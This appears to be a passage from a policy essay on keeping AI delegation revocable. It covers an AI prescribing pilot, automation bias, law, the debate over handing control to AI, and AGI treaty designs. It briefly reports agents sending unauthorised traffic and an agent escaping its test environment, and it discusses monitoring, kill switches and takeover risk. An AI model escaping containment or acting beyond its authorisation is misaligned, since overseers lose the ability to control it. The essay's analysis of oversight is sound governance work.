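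Other delegations continue because everyone has forgotten them. An agent can keep following an instruction after the person who gave it has changed jobs. In one 2026 survey, 82 percent of organisations found agents running that nobody had approved, and only a fifth had a process for retiring agents. A company that sells control tools commissioned the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues treat its figures as rough. They propose that every agent have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date, similar to a sunset clause in a law.

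Someone also has to detect the problem in time. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish how long it took to build a model and how long independent reviewers took to check it. If unanswered questions about one model carry over into the next, the people in charge are falling behind. Comparing the two times doesn't measure safety, though, since a long review can still be a bad one.

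### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is delegating one medical decision in stages. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

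Acne is a sensible choice, because a patient who gets the wrong cream can usually stop using it. The stages also match supervision to evidence, though 500 patients provide less evidence than it may seem. If the AI makes a harmful mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing even one such mistake is about 10 percent in the first 100 patients and 39 percent in the first 500. If the physician finds no mistakes in 500 cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6 percent. That may be acceptable for acne cream but would be far too high for a drug that can kill.

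The pilot needs rules for moving back a stage, because a delegation that only moves forward isn't really revocable. One rule could use the weekly sample. Suppose the physician checks 50 prescriptions a week and the state will accept an error rate of 1 percent. At that rate, a sample would contain three or more errors in only about 1.4 percent of weeks. If the true rate rose to 5 percent, this would happen in 46 percent of weeks, so the rule would usually catch the change within a few weeks. Three errors in a sample should therefore be enough to bring back approval of every prescription while someone investigates.

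Other events should move the pilot back to an earlier stage even if they happen only once. One is a serious injury. Another is the company replacing the model with a new version. The first 500 patients are evidence about the old version, so the count should start again. The same goes for adding a riskier drug to the list. The state should be able to order the return to an earlier stage by itself, while moving forward should require the agreement of the company, the state and the supervising physician.

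Somebody also has to keep enough doctors available. If the AI treats 1,000 patients a week and a doctor needs five minutes to check each prescription, going back to having doctors approve every prescription takes about 83 hours a week, or about two full-time doctors. If the company can't get them, the state will have to choose between leaving an unsafe system running and cutting patients off.

### Overseers who agree with the machine

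Utah's first stage assumes that a physician who reads the AI's prescription will notice when it is wrong. People are often bad at this. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated flight. Students with a computer aid that was usually right responded correctly to only 59 percent of the events it failed to point out, while students with no aid responded correctly to 97 percent.

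Experts also tend to follow AI suggestions that are wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

Office work gives people further reasons to agree with a computer. Poland used software to sort unemployed people into groups that qualified for different kinds of help. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in 100. It is hard to believe that the software was right in more than 99 percent of cases. A clerk who overrules the computer has to explain why and may get the blame, so it is easier to accept its answer and move on to the next person.

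People don't always defer to a risk score, though. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied software that scored reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. For a time, a fault caused it to show staff some incorrect scores, and they were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. The staff had their own information about each family, so they could check the scores against it.

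A person overseeing an AI's decisions should see the raw facts and record a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, at least for a sample of cases. Managers can also plant known errors, as airports do when they add images of weapons to X-rays of bags, and measure how many the overseers catch. The legal scholar Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them. He would make an agency show that its form of oversight works before relying on it, because otherwise the overseer mainly makes a flawed system look safe.

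### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to putting the test into law. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets benefits or a job. Makers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, disregard their output and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. It also includes a warning about people's tendency to rely too much on machines. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but they won't apply to most such systems until December 2027, or to AI built into products such as medical devices until August 2028. The Act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes.

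Even when the article applies, the organisation that runs the system will control the stop button. *The Law of Stop* (2026) finds that laws protecting people who deal with AI give them rights such as getting an explanation or contesting a decision, but none requires a mechanism for stopping the system. A hospital that discovers a dangerous fault must suspend its own use and notify the maker and the authorities, but it has no say in whether other hospitals keep using the system.

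Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. The word "solely" weakens this right because a company can add a person who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The article also has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A government could therefore pass a law allowing a scheme like Robodebt, though the law would have to include safeguards.

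American courts can hold officials responsible for what they delegate. Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* (2026) discusses a ruling from May in which a federal court in New York examined the government's use of ChatGPT to identify grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion. Such a ruling helps correct a decision afterwards, but only if someone has the money to sue.

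In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, including every copy under their control. The governor vetoed it. SB 53, the narrower law that followed, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, including some losses of control, but it doesn't itself require them to be able to shut a model down.

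In November 2024, the presidents of the United States and China agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement isn't binding, and it doesn't cover the information behind the decision. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the report was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. If an AI reported an attack with 99 percent confidence and a president had ten minutes to decide how to respond, the president would formally be in control but might have no independent reason to doubt the report.

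### Revocable on paper only

An organisation can pass every legal test and still be unable to take a decision back from an AI, because its staff have lost the skill to make it themselves. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths that can become cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28 percent of patients before it was introduced and 22 percent afterwards. The drop appeared within months, though the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers missed.

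Skills also disappear when people leave. Suppose a benefits agency has 200 caseworkers when it delegates its decisions to software, and each year 15 percent of the remaining caseworkers leave and are not replaced. After five years it has 89, and after ten it has 39. If it needs 80 people to run the service by hand, then in the sixth year it loses the practical ability to switch the software off. To prevent this, the agency could keep 80 trained people and have them decide all cases by hand for one week a year. That would be expensive, and the agency would face pressure to cut it every year the software worked.

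Competition also pushes organisations to hand decisions to AI. A bank that has people check the loans its AI approves will be slower than one that doesn't, and may lose customers before the unchecked loans go bad. The pseudonymous OpenAI employee roon, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Being Against Handoverism*, says that "it is easy to be against handoff in principle" but that organisations keep giving more of themselves to AI because those that do succeed.

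*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this argument to whole societies. Governments have had to give citizens' interests some weight because they needed people's taxes, labour and sometimes military service. Companies needed workers and customers. If AI takes over most of this work, people lose much of the influence that came from being needed, even if they keep every legal right. The changes also reinforce one another. Companies that depend less on people might lobby for laws that suit AI, which would make it easier to replace more people. All of this can happen without any AI seeking power, and through steps that don't individually look like giving up control.

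Critics reply that this argument overlooks what people could do with AI that serves them. Every voter could have an expert adviser that spots a harmful law and explains how to fight it. Pensioners produce little that governments need, yet in many democracies they are well protected because they vote. On this view, the real dangers are AI that doesn't do what people want and a few people who control too much of it, so the gradual process isn't a separate threat.

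The pensioners are a fair counterexample, but they live among working people who expect to grow old themselves. Countries whose governments rely on oil money may be a closer comparison. These governments depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less democratic, though Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If the comparison holds, countries very much need strong institutions before they stop needing people's work. The comparison also suggests that people could lose control without a bad AI or a coup, though nobody has shown that they would.

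### The case for a handover

Some people think that a handover would be good, or at least better than the alternatives. They argue from cases like self-driving cars, where insisting on a human driver means accepting extra deaths once the statistics show that the cars are safer. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports the general argument that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person.

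*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports the writer Scott Alexander's view that if people built a godlike AI and had convinced themselves that its goals were good, he would "rather let it choose its own direction", and humanity's too. Supporters of such a handover can add that human control in practice means control by particular humans, who have included Hitler and Stalin. An AI that wanted the best for everyone might be safer than an army of obedient machines that the next dictator could inherit. And if people freely chose the handover, they would be exercising self-determination.

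Others accept a handover reluctantly. An AI developer told Teslo that he would prefer a different outcome but saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and that a handover was still much better than everyone dying.

Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI given permanent control over decisions was benevolent, what democracy would mean under it, and when most of humanity would have consented. The first question is the hardest to answer. Self-driving cars build up a record over millions of trips, and regulators can recall them if the record turns bad. A permanent handover happens only once, and all the evidence beforehand would come from a time when people could still stop the AI. That evidence might show only how the AI behaves while people can stop it.

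A benevolent AI could also do most of its good work while people kept the power to overrule it. The loss from keeping that power is the harm they would do by using it foolishly. Suppose they are 95 percent sure that the AI is benevolent. If it is, their interference loses 2 units of value. If it isn't, the power to overrule it gives them a 50 percent chance of avoiding a loss of 100. Keeping the power then loses 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 on average and saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5, so they should keep it. At 97 percent confidence, keeping it loses 1.94 and saves 1.5, so they should give it up.

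With enough confidence, these numbers would favor a handover. But a permanent mistake could be far worse than 100, which would raise the confidence needed. By Popper's reasoning, consent doesn't remove the problem, because a majority that gives up the power to dismiss its rulers also takes that power from everyone who comes later. The best argument for a handover is the fear that a dictator will inherit obedient machines, but that fear supports spreading control over many bodies before it supports giving up control altogether.

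### Who actually wants one

In October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard about what he called a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace people as the main force directing society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his view that people share the consensus because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball published an adapted version, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), in November and noted that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

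On 25 November Mills reported in Axios, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity should, in many cases, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that where lives and safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he had imagined one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine oversight.

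Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and saying that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports that he opposed handing governance to AI but thought it clearly desirable in many cases to give AI more freedom in tasks such as driving or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks.

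Readers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements and called the Axios framing uncharitable at best, since everyone who uses an AI agent gives it some power to decide. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects instead that nobody voted for a project to build machines that replace people, so promising to govern the result democratically comes too late.

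Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks leaves out delegated authority, the subject of most of the disagreement. An AI that makes life-or-death decisions in a hospital does more than a task, but this is not a handover if the hospital can overrule the AI, withdraw it and still treat patients. On that reading, his February remark and his denial are compatible. The imagined economy is harder to reconcile with his denial. If AI systems decided what everyone received, people trying to take that power back would depend on those systems for their income. The essay offered this economy as a possibility and not a plan, so it doesn't prove that he wants a handover, but it is a reason to ask him which of the four parts of the test such an economy would pass.

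His rivals also gain by presenting Anthropic as the company that would give up on people. Their own plans should have to pass the same test.

### Limits on how capable AI may become

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, describes human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

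OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the N words that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and better predictors have lower scores. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute on a fixed text, but it is a strange way to compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small models of the time, and those models were not superintelligent. Perplexity also doesn't capture what a model can do once its developer gives it tools, more time to reason or a thousand copies of itself. A developer could therefore comply with the perplexity limit while its systems became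 much harder to control.

Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It would need all three to be a safeguard. OpenAI reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, and that the pause hurt it competitively. This is some evidence that OpenAI can stop, but the account is its own, and it controlled the pause.

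The rule that limits can loosen is weak if a developer judges its own safeguards. OpenAI, for example, would have a reason to find its safeguards sufficient whenever a rival is close. An outside body should have to agree before a limit loosens, and the limit should tighten again by default if monitoring gets worse. The UK AI Security Institute has found that monitoring is getting worse.

Mowshowitz doubts that any such plan would last. He argues that every alternative to a handover he has seen, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to survive. In an earlier post, *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he doubted that AI could remain a tool under human direction. If people kept control of AI far more capable than they are, they would get a better result each time they let it decide something, and anyone who refused would fall behind someone who didn't.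 To stay in control, people would have to keep refusing for as long as the AI existed.

Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, has sketched one answer, in which people use AI to monitor AI and well-behaved systems stay far enough ahead of dangerous ones to prevent serious harm. Mowshowitz thinks the post is excellent for its type, but points out that the plan needs a cap on the rate of progress and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz also reports that Apollo Research wants companies to tell governments how much of their AI development they have automated.

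Mowshowitz is probably right that nobody has described a stable way for people to stay in charge of superintelligence indefinitely, but one may still exist, since few people have worked on the question for long. Holding off on building superintelligence isn't automatically stable either, because every company and government that could gain by cheating has to be kept from doing so, and this gets harder as computers improve. But waiting leaves a society free to build superintelligence later, whereas handing over control may be irreversible.

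The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, addressed the issue on the same day as OpenAI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

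The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better place for such an agreement than a group of allies. But it works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding, so governments could easily sign a general promise of human control and then ignore it. Each government could instead promise to publish, for every important public service that AI runs, who has the authority to stop the system, when a shutdown was last tested, and how long the service could continue without the AI.

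## A worked design: a temporary international project to build AGI

William MacAskill has drafted a treaty under which several countries would build AGI together under a temporary arrangement. It combines a deadline, supermajority votes and control spread over many countries, so it is a good test of whether these devices work together. He modelled it on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

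### Intelsat, 1964 to 2001

After the Soviet Union sent the first person into space in April 1961, President Kennedy wanted a quick American victory, and the United States already led in communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes what followed. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build a satellite system with other countries. In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements creating Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager. Members put in capital and got satellite service, technical information and a financial return.

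Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, estimated from its telephone traffic. That gave the United States about 60 percent, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. But the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) lists 14 matters, such as budgets and the type of satellite, that needed the largest member's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. If members could not agree within 60 days, 8.5 points were enough for some of these. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 points between them, so if those three sided with the United States, European members could delay it on those matters but not stop it. Newcomers could get at most 17 percent of the votes in total, which kept the American share above half. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

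European governments accepted these terms because they were temporary. They had considered threatening to build a rival system, but lacked the technology. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so Europe could hope for a better deal later. The United States wanted to move fast and to control the early choices, above all the choice of a satellite that worked with cheap ground stations and so could serve poor countries. In return, it was willing to give up influence later.

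The treaty required a report on permanent terms by January 1969 and required the United States to call a conference within three months of receiving it. Talks began that February. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years after the target date. It capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much the country used the system, and took management away from COMSAT. It also made it easier for members to set up regional networks. Regional networks and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and the end of the Cold War removed one of Washington's main reasons for supporting it. Its members privatised it in 2001.

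The interim agreement had no expiry date, so it stayed in force until a new one replaced it. According to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the replacement needed the approval of two thirds of the members, together holding two thirds of the shares. The United States could therefore have kept its majority by refusing to sign. It probably signed because it had promised to renegotiate and had built the system partly to win other countries' goodwill.

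### MacAskill's draft

MacAskill sets out his version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He presents it as work in progress, expects many of the details to be wrong, and doesn't plan to continue this line of research. He has also become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable.

The draft has nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is also essential, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group so that China is more likely to join later. He concedes that the list is unjust to most of the world's people, but doubts that the United States would agree to have less influence.

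The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other founders 15 percent. The draft reserves 10 percent for all countries in good standing, and the project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Only countries can vote, in proportion to their equity. A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States could run the project day to day. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These decisions include the choice of AI company to do the work, limits on the AI's goals, when to deploy a model or publish its weights, and any change to the treaty. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) justifies this design by arguing that allies can provide most of the benefits of an international project by having real influence over only a few decisions.

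Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model's weights and split them among the nine founders, so that reassembling them would require the consent of six. This protects stored copies better than a running model, because computers normally need the decrypted weights to run it.

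Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations outside the project unless the project approved the training and could check that the model would not do much to automate AI research. Countries that stayed out of the project but respected this limit would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all trade in AI. The benefits are partly a security measure, since a country with nothing to gain from the project has more reason to steal the weights or attack the data centres. The ban on rival projects would still have a large gap if China neither joined nor stopped training models above the limit.

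The treaty is explicitly temporary. Members must agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner.

### Who can pass or block a decision

The voting rules don't give the protection they seem to, because the United States could start with a two-thirds majority on its own. It would need another 14.7 points if every share carried a vote, but companies' shares carry no votes, and presumably neither do shares that nobody has bought yet. On the first day, with all 23 points unsold, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting points, or 67.5 percent. If the 10 points for countries in good standing carry no votes either, its share would be even higher.

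| Shares that carry votes | US share of votes | Needed for two thirds of votes | Needed if two thirds of founders must also agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52% | US plus 14.7 points | US plus 14.7 points, including five other founders |
| 77 points (none of the 23 for sale) | 67.5% | US alone | US plus five other founders |
| 67 points (nor the 10 reserved) | 77.6% | US alone | US plus five other founders |

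The requirement for founders' consent is therefore essential. With it, any four of the other eight founders can block a major decision. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could do so together, and so could the four chip-making countries. But the draft treaty text that MacAskill appends to the proposal requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that text, the United States could amend the treaty alone on the first day, including by deleting the clause that makes it temporary.

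This looks like an oversight and would be easy to fix. The 1964 rule is more robust than a percentage because it requires a fixed number of votes from members other than the largest, no matter how many shares companies buy.

No rule in the draft lets the other members do anything that the United States opposes. Together they have at most 48 percent of the votes. Allies can stop the United States from releasing a model they think is dangerous, but if it wants to keep using such a model, their only recourse is the kill switch.

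The kill switches also need a clearer rule about who can use them. If each founder could use one alone, a single government could stop the project to win an unrelated dispute. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has proposed a different way to govern AGI, suggests that data centres should run only while they receive signed messages from enough countries. With nine founders, the centres might need messages from six, which would let any four shut them down by withholding theirs.

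### What would make the United States renegotiate?

Permanent terms would change the treaty, so they too would need American votes. The draft has no rule for what happens if the talks fail. If the temporary terms continue, as Intelsat's did, the United States can keep its majority by rejecting every offer. If the treaty lapses, the ban on rival training ends too, and the United States can continue alone, using the data centres on its soil. Either way, the deadline puts more pressure on the other members than on the United States.

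The conditions that helped bring about Intelsat's renegotiation may also be missing. Countries that were behind in satellites expected to catch up, but a country that controls AGI may pull further ahead. The United States depends on foreign chip suppliers now, but it might not after AGI has designed and built new factories. Intelsat's votes also shifted as other countries used more of the system, whereas the AGI draft fixes each founder's share. Forethought wants fixed shares because, if votes followed population, a country might take control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. That fear is reasonable, but fixed shares also mean that American voting power would not decline automatically.

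A promise to share later may not be enough. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, recalls that Roosevelt and Churchill agreed during the Second World War that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war unless both decided to stop. In 1946, once the bomb worked, Congress cut Britain off from the technology it had helped develop.

Three changes would make the AGI deadline more than a formality. First, if the talks failed, the treaty could impose a default that the strongest member dislikes, such as capping the American vote at 50 percent in the first year, 45 percent in the second and 40 percent after that. Second, the cap should apply to votes and not equity, because with 40 percent of the equity the United States would still hold 40 of the 77 voting points, which is a majority. Third, the founders could withhold their parts of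 the encryption key from any new model until the members agreed on permanent terms.

The most useful change would be for members to write a complete set of fallback terms at the start, while each still needs the others. Waiting until five years after AGI would probably mean negotiating when the United States needs its allies least. Forethought favors waiting because it expects people to design better institutions after more thought and with AI's help, but members could still replace the fallback terms later if enough of them agreed on something better. The United States might refuse to sign such a treaty. If so, the other countries would at least learn that it did not intend to give up its majority before they had handed over their money and chips.

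### Selling shares in AGI

Bostrom would rather rely on companies and property law than on a new international organisation. Under his model, one or more companies build AGI, and people anywhere can buy shares in them. Foreign governments can too, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. The country where a company is based regulates it and can stop an unsafe product, but promises not to nationalise it. Bostrom is not strongly committed to the idea, but thinks it could start immediately because it is close to how AI companies already work.

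He argues mainly that American law protects investors better than allies. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, but the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, even if the owner is foreign. Wide ownership would also give influential people in many countries a personal reason to oppose a seizure. A project owned by the US government alone would exclude about 96 percent of the world's population.

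Compensation protects the value of an investment much better than it protects control. In 1980 the US Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million for the Black Hills, which the government had seized a century earlier in breach of a treaty. They have refused the money because they want the land. Shareholders whose company had just built superintelligence could similarly be offered a fair payment but have no say over what the AI does.

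They may not have had much say to begin with. Bostrom's illustration includes ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000. If 1 percent of all shares were special and the rest ordinary, the special shareholders would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom wants profits and votes to be widely spread, but the model doesn't guarantee this. One commenter objects that the plan would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors whose work has made the world less safe. Bostrom replies that governments could tax the largest gains more heavily.

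The model has no end date either. Bostrom intends it for the period before full superintelligence and hopes that governments will then reform it with the help of AI advisers. By that time the owners could be far richer than any government that wanted to change the rules.

### Agreeing not to build it

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that countries stop instead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit and slightly less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

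A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and either country could veto any decision. Other members could suggest amendments but not vote on them. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

| | Intelsat for AGI | Open global investment | Halt agreement |
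|---|---|---|---|
| Who has most power | The United States, with 52% of equity | The host government and holders of special shares | The United States and China |
| What others can block | Major decisions, if four other founders object | Depends on how shares and votes are distributed | Nothing, unless they join the council |
| When the terms end | Within five years of AGI or by 2045, with no fallback | No date | No date, but a review every three years |
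| How a member leaves | No procedure | Sells its shares | Gives 12 months' notice and gives up its large chip clusters |

The halt has no end date, so either the United States or China could keep it in force after everyone else thought it safe to resume development. That could be a serious mistake, but later leaders could correct it by lifting the ban. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would sacrifice benefits, expose some secrets and create some openings for authoritarian government, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

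Leaving would be legal but very hard. A country could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During the 12 months' notice, it would have to disable or hand over its chip-making equipment and every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The ban would in effect still apply after the country left, because members could sabotage or bomb its data centres if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These terms are harsh, but a country that kept its chips could start the race again.

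Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal, about as long as the fastest builders have needed to complete a large data centre. Members could then leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. Finke assumes that members have no reliable way to stop one another, in which case a country that feels trapped may cheat. The 12-month rule makes more sense if inspectors can remove the chips.

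Finke also surveyed major treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specified what would have to be achieved before its limits could end. He proposes a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safely raising the limit on computing power. The United States and China would still have to accept those conditions. They are more likely to if they agree at the start that the limit will rise in small steps, because a mistaken step could then be stopped before the next one.

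## What makes limits hold against those able to break them

An agreement to raise AI limits in small steps would last only as long as the United States and China chose to keep it, because no higher authority could enforce it. Rulers are in a similar position at home. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech, and over the next two years the secret police executed about 680,000 people. Yet in July 1974 President Richard Nixon, who commanded the most powerful armed forces in the world, obeyed a Supreme Court order to hand over the tapes that ended his presidency. The court could not have forced him to, but Congress would very probably have removed him if he had refused, and he could not count on soldiers and officials to keep him in office.

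### Why a clear rule helps people resist

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) uses game theory to explain when limits on a ruler hold. In its model, a limit lasts only if the ruler is better off respecting it, which depends on whether citizens will act together against a breach. Coordinating them is hard because most breaches hurt some people much more than others.

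Suppose a ruler governs two groups, A and B, that each start with 8 units of wealth. The ruler takes 3 from B. If the ruler gets away with it, both groups expect to lose another 2 to later abuses. Resisting costs a group 1. The two groups together can remove the ruler and recover B's 3 units, but neither can do it alone. With these illustrative numbers, the groups end up with:

| | B resists | B gives in |
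|---|---|---|
| A resists | A 7, B 7 | A 5, B 3 |
| A stays out | A 6, B 2 | A 6, B 3 |

Each group does better by resisting only if the other also resists. The ruler therefore stays in power whenever each group expects the other to keep quiet, even though both would gain by resisting together.

Group A, which the ruler hasn't yet wronged, is less willing to resist than group B. Let p be the chance that the other group resists. A gets 5 + 2p on average by resisting and 6 by staying out, so it resists only if p is above one half. B gets 2 + 5p on average by resisting and 3 by giving in, so it resists if p is above one fifth.

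A written rule can raise p. If the constitution only requires a president to govern fairly, A may see a 30 percent chance that B will treat an act as a breach and resist. If it requires the president to leave by a certain date, everyone can see when the president has stayed too long and knows that everyone else can see it too, which might raise p to 90 percent. Sonia Mittal and Weingast, in a passage quoted in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), write that by defining transgressions, "constitutions help citizens coordinate against potential violations". *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) extends the idea to law in general. Ordinary people can punish rule-breakers by refusing to cooperate with them, but they need clear, stable and public rules to agree on whom to punish.

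Officials face the same problem as the two groups. Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* that publicising human rights laws can restrain a government, because the laws affect how officials expect one another to respond when a superior orders an abuse. Refusing is less risky for an official who expects colleagues to refuse too.

A ruler can also split the opposition by sharing the proceeds. If A receives 1.5 of the 3 units taken from B, A ends up with 7.5 by staying out and 7 by helping to remove the ruler. A clearer rule would not help B, because A already knows about the breach and profits from it.

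Rulers also need a reason to keep the bargain. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* lists mutual benefit and clear public limits among the conditions for a constitution that enforces itself. In 1215 English barons made King John accept Magna Carta, which allowed 25 of them to seize his castles if he broke it. Within about ten weeks he had persuaded the pope to annul it, and civil war followed.

### When the ruler needs fewer people

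The game assumes that a ruler falls if both groups resist. Let r be the chance that joint resistance works, and c the cost of taking part. A then resists only if:

p × r > c / 2

With p at 0.9, c at 1 and resistance certain to work, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.5, so A resists. If AI takes over enough of the soldiers' and clerks' work to reduce r to 0.5, the left side falls to 0.45 and A does not resist, even though the rule is as clear as before and A is just as sure that B will resist. Making the rule clearer could only raise p, and even a p of 1 would raise the left side only to 0.5, which still gives A no reason to resist.

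Surveillance raises c. If the ruler can identify and later punish everyone who takes part, so that c doubles to 2, A would need p × r to be above 1, which is impossible. Surveillance can also lower p, because people who can't talk safely have trouble finding out who else would resist. AI systems that refuse unlawful orders would raise r again by making the ruler depend on somebody's consent, as long as the ruler can't retrain them.

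### Sixty attempts to outstay a term

Presidential term limits are a good test of Weingast's theory because breaches are easy to see. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, studied 234 cases since 2000, in 106 countries, in which a president's permitted time in office was running out. They counted 60 serious attempts to get round the limit, 40 of which succeeded.

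| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Have the courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the president expects to control | 6 | 2 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

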